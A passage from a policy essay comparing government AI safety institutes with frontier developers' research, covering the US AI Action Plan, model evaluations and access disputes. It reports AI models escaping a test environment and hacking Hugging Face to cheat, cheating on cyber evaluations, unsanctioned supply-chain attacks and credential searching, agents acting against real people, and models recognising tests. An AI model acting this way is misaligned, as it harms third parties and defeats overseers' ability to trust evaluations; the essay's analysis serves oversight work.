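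The wording is better evidence of influence. Anthropic asked for national security evaluations "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and the plan uses the same phrase. OpenAI wanted the government to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence" and to compare American AI with that of competitors, and the plan assigns both tasks to the institute. Anthropic also suggested sharing threat intelligence through channels modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that serve critical infrastructure, and the White House proposed an AI version of these centers. NIST later described the institute as "industry's primary point of contact", which is similar to OpenAI's term "front door".

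These resemblances make influence plausible, but the phrases are common in Washington, and many organisations were worried about Chinese models after DeepSeek released R1 that January. Other respondents may have made the same requests. Just Security listed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for Democracy and Technology among them, and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sent a separate response on 14 March. OpenAI and Google noted in their letters that the government could reuse the contents without attribution, so an official could legitimately have copied a passage without leaving any trace of its source.

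Comparing letters can also miss influence. The plan's main proposal for safety research is a programme on interpretability (understanding how a model produces its answers), control and resistance to attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, would lead it with the institute and the National Science Foundation. Developers study all three subjects in their own safety research, yet the three letters contain no request for such a programme. Developers may have suggested it privately, or another respondent may have suggested it. The White House's own stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence.

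Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published the day the plan was released, that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's submission. It cited a review of federal regulations that impede AI innovation as an example, though its March letter had made a narrower request, to remove barriers to federal agencies' own use of AI. Anthropic also listed what it thought the plan lacked, including stronger transparency requirements for developers, and objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again.

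Some of the plan came from the administration's own politics. For example, the plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, a change none of the three companies had requested.

By 27 August 2026, the Wilson Center counted seven of the plan's 103 recommendations as completed, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. There was too little public information to verify the other 33. The center cited the institute's published evaluations of three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, as evidence that federal testing was working. The public results thus come from the kind of testing that burdens American developers' competitors.

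### A request for structural constraints

Some respondents wanted far more than testing. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) called today's AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable". The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 pause letter, asked the White House for a moratorium on developing systems that could escape human control and a mandatory off switch on advanced systems, but the plan includes neither.

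The government's framing of the question had made that outcome likely. According to NITRD, the plan was meant to sustain American dominance in AI and ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper companies. Anyone proposing a moratorium therefore had to challenge the plan's purpose, which voluntary testing already fitted. Companies could have influenced the framing earlier, but the letters cannot show whether they did.

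In a comment on Anthropic's summary of its proposals, a reader on the online forum LessWrong wished that the company had asked for changes to "what AI gets built in the first place, not just testing it afterwards".

### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

In July 2024 the US institute published draft guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, general-purpose models that could help with serious attacks as well as useful work. It advised developers to anticipate misuse, protect their models from theft and measure the risks before release. NIST took comments until September and issued a second draft in January 2025.

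The second draft gave more attention to marginal risk, the extra danger a model creates beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a model gives a novice dangerous instructions that the novice could find just as easily in a library, the marginal risk is close to zero. NIST also extended the guidance to other organisations in the supply chain, such as companies that host models or build products with them, and added appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological misuse.

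The first two changes suited developers. Attention to marginal risk helps companies such as Meta that have released models for anyone to download, and guidance for the whole supply chain spreads the responsibility. Google made a similar argument in its Action Plan letter two months later, saying that developers often cannot see how others use their models and should not be responsible for customers' misuse. But academic researchers had also promoted the marginal-risk test, in work on open models published before NIST's first draft. The two drafts do not show whose comments persuaded NIST.

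### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is one of the broadest public agendas for AI safety research. It came out of an expert conference that the Singapore government hosted in April 2025, and the organisers published it that May. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, staff of several governments' safety institutes, and academics from American and Chinese universities.

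The agenda has three parts, and only the first is mainly about evaluation. That part covers measuring a system's abilities and estimating the harm it could do. The second is about building trustworthy systems, which includes specifying what a system should do, training it to do that and verifying the result. The third is about control after release, including monitoring systems, intervening when they misbehave and making society more resilient to failures.

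The agenda therefore covered more than testing even though developers participated, but it included no programme on structural constraints. The consensus concerns technical research and leaves licensing and caps on computing power to policymakers, although some of its topics, such as monitoring through computing hardware, could help enforce a cap. Academics led the drafting, which may explain the agenda's breadth. The published document names the participants but not who proposed, opposed or removed each topic, so readers cannot tell from it how much the company researchers changed it.

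### Whose evidence appears in public comments

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence that people and organisations send to US officials. The researchers selected 40 federal notices about AI, from ten agencies, that had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. The notices had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments under two pages, copies from mass campaigns and supplementary files, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations, checked its accuracy against comments they had marked by hand, and sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

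Businesses were the largest group of commenters but cited sources less often than other organisations did. For a comment of typical length, the researchers' statistical model predicts about four citations from a business, seven from a trade association, nine from a civil society group and ten from a university. Individuals cited sources least often. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society groups more than three times as often. Trade associations cited legal sources over three times as often as businesses did, perhaps because companies describe their experience and leave the legal argument to their associations.

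The researchers had expected businesses to rely most on their own work, as an earlier study had found in the food industry. About half of business comments cited the organisation's own material, but this share did not differ reliably from other groups'. Thirty-eight organisations produced 55 per cent of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade or coalition bodies. The researchers write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but their figures show that 40 per cent of the research universities cited was their own, compared with 16 per cent for businesses.

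Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture, in which companies gain control by flooding regulators with technical material. On this evidence, comments from universities and civil society contain more documented research per page than those from companies.

That does not mean officials give it more weight, because the study measured what commenters supplied and could not trace its effect on decisions. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying and congressional testimony, so those with good access may have little reason to cite many sources in a public letter.

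The results also apply only loosely to frontier developers. The business category covers every kind of company, and the researchers counted company blog posts and technical reports as websites, although developers publish much of their safety evidence in those forms. In Anthropic's letter to the White House, for example, five of the seven footnotes cite material by the company or its chief executive. One supports the claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic had found this in its own tests and checked it in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes.

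## Whether institute research repeats or adds to developers' research

The American and British institutes helped check Anthropic's finding about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they spent public money on a question the company was already studying. If that is typical, governments may be paying for research that developers would do anyway. But a company has a stake in how its own model performs, so an outside check may be worth the cost.

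A public study can relate to company research in four ways:

- Repetition means that an institute asks a question a developer has already answered, uses much the same methods and learns little that is new.
- An independent check addresses the same question, but the institute chooses its own tests and has no commercial interest in the result.
- An addition answers a question that developers have not studied in public.
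- A study depends on company access if the institute needs a developer to supply an unreleased model, switch off safeguards or share private data.

Institute research can depend on developers whether it repeats or adds to their research. For example, the AI Security Institute's attacks on frontier companies' internal monitors added to the companies' research but required their consent.

### When a second test is worth paying for

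Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, explained why governments should sometimes repeat companies' work. A developer has a reason to design safety tests that are easy to pass, because its reputation may suffer if its model fails. Hiring an outside firm only partly solves the problem, because a firm that wants more work from the developer also has a reason to be lenient, as some financial auditors have been. They concluded that public and philanthropic support for evaluations could be valuable however much work the companies were doing themselves.

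The argument applies better to independent checks than to exact repetition. An institute that reruns a developer's test with the same settings can catch a false or mistaken score, but the rerun will not show that the test was too easy.

Evaluation results depend heavily on test settings. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute showed that raising the cap on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured ability, and even how fast the field seems to be advancing. A developer could therefore make a model look safer by stopping a test early, without misreporting anything. Cheating can also make scores too high. In July 2026 the institute found that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score does not always mean that a model has the skill being tested.

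### What developers publish about safety

Delaney and colleagues also found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the category that fitted it best. Of these, 31 (39 per cent) were about methods for training models on human judgements, 19 were about interpretability, and ten were about robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when it receives unusual inputs. Only nine were about safety evaluations. The other 11 covered five smaller subjects, including honesty and power-seeking. None were about control or the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another.

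Delaney and colleagues tried to explain and predict the pattern by asking whether each kind of research would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful as well as less offensive, so companies have a commercial reason to study it. A fundamentally safer alternative to today's methods, however, might take years to develop and be less capable at first.

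The count is more than two years old and partly out of date. The researchers expected companies to take up AI control if outsiders showed it was promising. By July 2026, several frontier companies had internal monitors for the British institute to attack.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a larger sample. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by staff at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from companies, and sorted these into eight categories:

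- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- risks after release
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Company research was increasingly about alignment and testing. Companies' attention to bias had declined, leaving the subject mainly to universities.

The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and behaviour, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Among all the generative AI papers, not just those on safety, about 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers matched. When the researchers divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, companies had about eight papers on misinformation and universities had 53. Companies had only six on behavioural problems, a group that included persuasion and sycophancy (a model's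 tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The keyword search may have missed relevant work, such as a paper that referred to "manipulation" but not "persuasion".

Strauss and colleagues attributed the gaps partly to commercial incentives and partly to a preoccupation with existential risk. Their figures are stronger evidence for the gaps than for either cause. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Government scientists who follow the most-cited work will therefore often start from company ideas, even if no company contacts them.

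Neither study captures all the testing that companies do. Much of their published testing appears in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, and Delaney and colleagues counted only papers.

### The British agenda beside the companies' categories

No similar count seems to exist for the institutes. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected papers from 35 research groups, including the UK institute, but pooled the institute's papers with the others. The table below therefore gives only a rough comparison between the two counts of company papers and the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) and the institute's later work. Figures out of 80 come from Delaney and colleagues, and the other company figures from Strauss and colleagues.

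| Subject | Developers' published research | UK institute | Rough relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | 9 of 80 papers; a growing focus by 2025 | Central to its work | Large overlap |
| Training on human feedback | 31 of 80 papers | Not a listed priority | Mostly left to developers |
| Interpretability | 19 of 80 papers | Not a listed priority; some work on models' internals | Mostly left to developers |
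| Control | None of 80 papers | Several studies; free software since October 2025 | Addition at first, now overlapping |
| Persuasion and related behaviour | About six papers in five years | One of six risk areas | Addition |
| Bias | Mostly left to universities | Outside its focus since February 2025 | Gap on both sides |
| Interactions between AI systems | None of 80 papers | Not a listed priority | Gap on both sides |
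| Copyright | About two papers in five years | Not a listed priority | Gap on both sides |

The agenda has six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Criminal misuse fits the institute's preference for subjects where government has special expertise. With government partners, the institute wrote requests for help with crimes, such as hiding embezzlement from a company's auditors. It gave these requests to several models, and another model graded each response as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. Developers can run such a test themselves, but the institute could draw on law enforcement's knowledge of how criminals work.

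The AI Security Institute's recent output focuses heavily on testing. Its blog has 41 posts from 1 January to 26 October 2026, and nine of them are announcements, joint statements or advice. Judging by their titles and summaries, 16 of the remaining 32 report tests of what models can do or how they behave, and at least half of those tests concern cyberattacks. The other 16 are split equally among safeguards and oversight, AI's effects on people, evaluation tools, and the security of the institute's own systems. Blog posts are a poor substitute for papers, and someone else might sort a few of them differently. But the institute seems to devote a larger share of its published work to evaluation than developers did in the papers that Delaney and colleagues counted.

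### Comparing rival companies' models

The AI Security Institute's broadest public study, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, appeared in December 2025 and drew on two years of tests. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that models matched or beat human experts in several areas and that protection against misuse varied substantially between developers.

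A developer could test its own models and the public versions of its competitors' products. It would rarely get access to a competitor's unreleased model, and it would have a motive to publish only the comparisons that favored it. The report therefore added to developers' research, although it depended on access from many companies.

One of the report's best-known figures, that open-source models were four to eight months behind closed ones, came from "external data" rather than the AI Security Institute's own tests. The institute later measured the gap itself, but only for cyber abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

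Any large developer could have measured this gap, because anyone can download the open models. But developers have conflicting motives. A wide gap helps a closed developer sell its product, while a narrow one strengthens the case for tighter chip controls on China, which Anthropic and OpenAI both supported. Public measurement is useful here because the result affects policy and developers have a stake in it.

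In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the US institute reached a different figure, placing the model about eight months behind the frontier. The two results don't clearly contradict each other, because the US institute combined several kinds of ability while the British one looked only at cyber tasks.

The American work on DeepSeek had begun by September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned of censorship. CAISI had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates DeepSeek lags*.

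American developers had the means and a strong motive to publish such a comparison, but customers would have had reason to distrust it. The government's version was more credible in that respect because the government had no product to sell. But the government wasn't neutral either. MeriTalk reported that the Trump administration had ordered the comparison, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a contest between American and "adversary" AI. The comparison also included cost and adoption, which measure commercial success, not safety.

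### Persuasion, everyday use and shared software

The institute's 76,000-participant persuasion study adds more clearly to developers' research. Developers had the means to do similar work. One paper in Strauss and colleagues' sample introduced persuasion tests for frontier models and rated persuasion a higher risk than cyberattacks. But a company gains little from publishing proof that its chatbot can change people's political views, and such proof might encourage regulation. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*, the institute found that a chatbot spreading propaganda can be 50 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI.

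The institute's Trends Report also states that more than a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Developers hold much richer data because they have records of the conversations. But each company sees only its own users, and its records could reveal problems that expose it to lawsuits.

In 2026 the AI Security Institute studied the use of AI agents on a large scale by analysing 177,000 tools that agents can call. This approach can show what people build agents to do, but it reveals less about private conversations. Strauss and colleagues proposed graded access to company records. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand what they needed. The institute's agenda includes a smaller step in this direction, a plan to work with developers and law enforcement to analyse criminals' requests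 to AI systems.

Inspect, the institute's free testing software, is valuable in a different way. Researchers use it to give a model a task, let the model use tools or hold a long conversation, and score the result, sometimes with another model grading it. The institute released Inspect in April 2024 and later added dozens of ready-made evaluations and secure environments for testing agents. Beaumont reported in December 2025 that governments, companies and academics around the world were using the institute's tools.

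Every frontier developer can build software like Inspect for itself, and some might publish it, but their competitors would be reluctant to depend on it. A public body has a better reason to maintain common tools, and researchers can check one another's results more easily when they use the same software. Publicly maintained tools also save developers money, so Inspect benefits them as well as their critics.

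### Two assessments of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both published results for Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability prompted the American testing framework. The table lists the main results from the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and the Anthropic results collected in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

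| | AI Security Institute | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | A step up from earlier models | A leap in finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Tests | Hacking puzzles and two simulated networks | Flaws in real software, and "smart contracts" that handle money on a blockchain |
| Main results | Solved expert puzzles 73 per cent of the time; took over a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts | Exploited every smart-contract flaw tested; often wrote exploits that let an attacker run any code |

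They agree that the model was much better at exploiting flaws. The institute's corporate network test required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 sets of cyber tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend. That estimate is only partly independent confirmation because it includes the British results.

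Anthropic's claim about finding new flaws is harder to confirm. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose far above their 2025 level after Anthropic gave selected partners the model. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, so the partners may just have searched harder. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The British tests do not resolve the question, because they combined finding flaws with exploiting them.

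Only the institute tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack on the institute's simulated networks. It explained that these networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

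The AI Security Institute's first results also seem to have understated the model. Epoch AI distinguished an early version of Mythos Preview from the stronger one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April. When the institute tested a newer version, the model took over the corporate network in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed the second network, which the earlier version had failed to do, in three of ten. An independent test can be competent and honest and still produce outdated results if the tester has an old version.

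### GPT-6 Astra and an accident during testing

OpenAI and the British institute had contrasting findings about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI had counted serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 serious flags and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. In the institute's simulations, however, Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other programs rely on, more often than Sol.

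Both results can be correct, because a model may misbehave less often overall while doing one harmful thing more often. OpenAI's own figures included a similar exception, as Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. The company also cautioned on 9 September that finding no failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings. Still, someone who read only the overall count could have missed the risk the institute found.

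The institute unexpectedly encountered this kind of behaviour in its own testing. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reported that in ten of 122 runs, an agent acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the internet. Most of these actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters.

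Neither model was commercially available in the form the institute used, so a university could not have run the same test. The institute later investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way and published its findings, so the accident added to public knowledge in a way that depended on company access. The accident also showed that each new laboratory that repeats a dangerous test is another place where something can go wrong.

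### What both sides keep private

Outsiders can compare only the work that companies and governments publish. The AI Security Institute says its work is too sensitive to publish all its methods and aims, and its agenda gives no details of its research on dual-use science. Before the Trends Report, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. There is even less evidence from the American institute after the reported order to stop publishing.

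Developers also keep research private. Delaney and colleagues pointed out that publishing a safety technique may help competitors build better products, or show attackers what they need to defeat. They thought work on robustness was especially likely to stay unpublished. Sometimes researchers may not want to write a paper. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and suggested that competition and the company's shift towards products were partly responsible.

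Because of this secrecy, outsiders could misjudge whether a piece of public research is new. A developer may have run a large persuasion experiment years ago and kept the results secret, in which case the British study repeated work that nobody outside the company knew about. An institute's biology test may look like a copy of a company's test but draw on classified knowledge that the company lacks. Nobody can therefore calculate what share of public research repeats developers' work.

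Institutes could reduce the uncertainty without publishing anything dangerous. For each unpublished evaluation, they could disclose the general subject, the date, whether the developer had already run a similar test, and whether the two results matched.

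## The argument that public safety work needs close developer cooperation

An institute can check a developer's results only if the developer lets it test the same model. Supporters of close cooperation build on this fact, and their argument has four steps:

1. The most capable models are private, and outsiders cannot study them properly without help. Araujo and colleagues thought it natural that institutes would need to work closely with the companies. AISI credits Anthropic and OpenAI with supplying unpublished tools and details of their safeguards for its tests.
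2. Institutes cannot compel access. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six ways of governing AI, notes that the UK institute cannot force a company to disclose information, change a model or delay a release.
3. Most people with the relevant skills work for the companies. The British taskforce that became the institute complained in 2023 of how hard AI researchers were to hire, and OpenAI's 2026 plan for the American institute relied partly on temporary tours of duty.
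4. A finding reduces risk only if the developer acts on it. NIST gives voluntary product improvements as a purpose of its testing agreements, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have described repairs they made after government testers found weaknesses.

These steps make a good case for access to models and regular technical contact, but a weaker one for other kinds of involvement. A tester may need a company engineer to explain how a filter works, but does not need the engineer's employer to help pay for grants or choose research topics.

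### What testers miss without deeper access

Anyone can test the public version of a model by typing in requests and reading the answers, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes in a capability test of GPT-6 Astra, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. A model that completes 30 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 40 would score 70 per cent under OpenAI's rule and 30 per cent if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI's rule is the more cautious one because it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss it. A tester who has a version that doesn't refuse can measure whether the model can do those tasks instead of assuming an answer.

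Rare failures are harder to find. If a tester runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests about one time in 20. At 100 million requests a day, it would fail 300,000 times a day. More tests help, but access to the model's internals or training data gives testers other ways to look for failures.

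| What the tester has | What the tester can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public version | Try ordinary requests and attempts to get round the safeguards | Abilities that the model refuses to show |
| A version without safeguards, and permission to train it further | Measure what the model can do when it cooperates | Behaviour that appears only after an unknown trigger |
| The model's parameters and internal activity | Look for signs that the model recognises a test or is holding back | Why the model learned a behaviour; many internal signals are hard to interpret |
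| Training data and records | Check for poisoned documents, or test questions that the model has already seen | The effect of any one document among billions |

The backdoors in the data-poisoning study show why the last row matters. A tester without the training data would have to guess the trigger.

Even complete access to a model cannot prove that a dangerous ability is absent, though it does improve the evidence. Rost argues that access to parameters and training logs would not solve the problem of models that recognise a test and change their behaviour, and cites research in which models detected tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy. Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to catch this, but according to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway.

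### How voluntary access narrowed in September 2026

Good relations with developers seem the obvious way for an institute to get access it cannot compel. That idea was tested in early September 2026, when Anthropic withheld its new model, Mythos 5.1, from the UK institute before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

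On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the models with British testers until American authorities had tested them, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

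On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)).

Both companies had signed memoranda with the British government and had worked closely with the institute for more than a year, but this did not protect the institute's access when a third party intervened. The risk was already visible in July, when Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

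Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is less clear. The American policy may explain it, but Martino Lena thought good faith, commercial judgement and outside pressure were all possible explanations. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. The company made both decisions itself and could reverse either. Rost adds that when a developer refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

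A defender of cooperation can fairly reply that Britain got the policy reversed through talks, less than three weeks after the request became public. A British law might not have worked any better, because a company facing a British legal duty that conflicted with an American request could have kept its model off the British market.

### What compulsory access has delivered in the European Union

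The European Union is the best test of whether legal powers can replace voluntary access. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has had the power to demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate models under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

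The best-documented result so far is the AI Office's first formal requests for information. The office sent them on 24 August, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, found supervision very cooperative before August. Now the office expects companies to have their documents ready. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. There seems to be no public example yet of the office carrying out a test that a developer had resisted, so it is too early to say whether compulsion produces better findings.

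Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than law. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit responsible for this work had 36 people when the powers took effect, so the EU may struggle to follow up on the demands it can now make. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, though it can't make a developer cooperate.

An incident in July showed how little a legal duty may achieve without enforcement. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Providers' duties under the Act had applied since August 2025, but the Commission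 could not enforce them for the first year.

Martino Lena argues that the AI Office still depends on developers' definitions. Most enforcement relies on a voluntary code of practice, which specifies the stages at which a company must disclose information but largely leaves the company to decide what is relevant. She proposes that the regulator write a public list of the judgement calls developers make, such as how to count a refusal or when to stop testing. Companies would have to explain each choice, and outsiders could compare them.

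Hungary has proposed a more direct method of placing EU safety teams inside the companies. The teams would see far more than they could learn from any document request. But they would also work every day beside the people they were assessing, so compulsory access could create the same closeness that worries critics of voluntary cooperation.

### Finding skills outside the companies

The claim that companies hold most of the skills was stronger in 2023, before the UK institute had hired a large technical team. But several of the institute's leaders came from frontier developers, so hiring has reduced its need to borrow company staff more than it has reduced the companies' intellectual influence.

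The mix of skills needed also depends on the research question. Araujo and colleagues suggested that countries important to the semiconductor supply chain, such as Japan and the Netherlands, could specialise in the governance of computing power. That work relies more on chip engineers than on people who train language models, and most chip engineers don't work for frontier developers.

Public researchers can build skills on open models without asking for permission, because these models allow the kinds of access that closed developers grant case by case. But most developers of open models keep their training data private, and the models trail the frontier by several months on the UK institute's cyber tests. If the institute tested only open models, it could learn of a dangerous new ability months after a closed developer's customers had started using it, and it would learn nothing about that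 developer's private safeguards.

### Who else can act on a finding

The fourth step is only partly right. Only the developer of a closed model can retrain it or repair its filters, and the safeguard work of 2025 suggests that private, detailed reports lead to quick repairs. But a bank can choose not to buy a model, a hospital can restrict its use, and the operators of a power grid can fix their software before attackers have the same tool. To do this they need published findings, or at least a warning, and they get neither from a tester who reports only to the developer.

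Governments can also act, as the US Commerce Department did in June when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Amazon reportedly warned officials about the problem, so they did not need an institute's close relationship with Anthropic to learn of it.

Rost compares the UK institute with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025 and can order changes to a device or recall it. Rost rated the FDA "strong" and the institute "failing" on the ability to correct a system. These are one person's ratings, and most of the devices do a single narrow job, which makes them much easier to assess than a general-purpose model. Still, the FDA works closely with manufacturers and depends on their data. It can refuse to approve a device if the manufacturer withholds that data, but a developer that refuses to work with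 the UK institute can still release its model immediately.

### Staying close to industry when nobody makes the rules

In 2024 Araujo and colleagues gave a reason why close cooperation with developers need not be dangerous. If other agencies regulate, an institute is better placed to collaborate with companies because it can concentrate on the science and advise the regulators. A company's engineers may speak more frankly to institute staff who cannot fine the company. The regulator, which has kept its distance from the company, then decides what to do.

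Aviation in the United States has a similar division of labour. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes and enforces the rules. Although the board does not make rules, it can subpoena evidence. An institute could therefore follow the 2024 argument and still have a legal right to information, rather than depending on developers' consent.

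Public safety work that doesn't depend on developers' voluntary cooperation requires a regulator, and neither Britain nor the United States has one with general authority over frontier models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models and stop dangerous activity, and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 set up another voluntary process. According to The Straits Times, President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. A California law, SB 53, also requires incident reports. Officials can learn from these reports that something has gone wrong, but the measures don't give any agency the job of deciding whether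 a model is safe enough to release.

China is closer to the 2024 model in form, because its internet regulator makes binding rules and the institutions in CnAISDA do not. But the regulator's rules deal mainly with content.

Where there is no regulator, an institute's mistakes are more serious. If its staff grow too sympathetic to a company and play down a finding, no other agency has the job of reviewing it. Ministers may also treat the institute's voluntary tests as their entire policy. Araujo and colleagues did see benefits in giving a single agency both expertise and regulatory power. They thought it could write technically sounder rules and make it easier for academics and civil society to contribute. The EU's AI Office is the nearest working example.

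### Legal testing powers in Britain

British ministers have moved towards legal powers but have not committed to using them widely. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that in October the government was planning changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. That month it also proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

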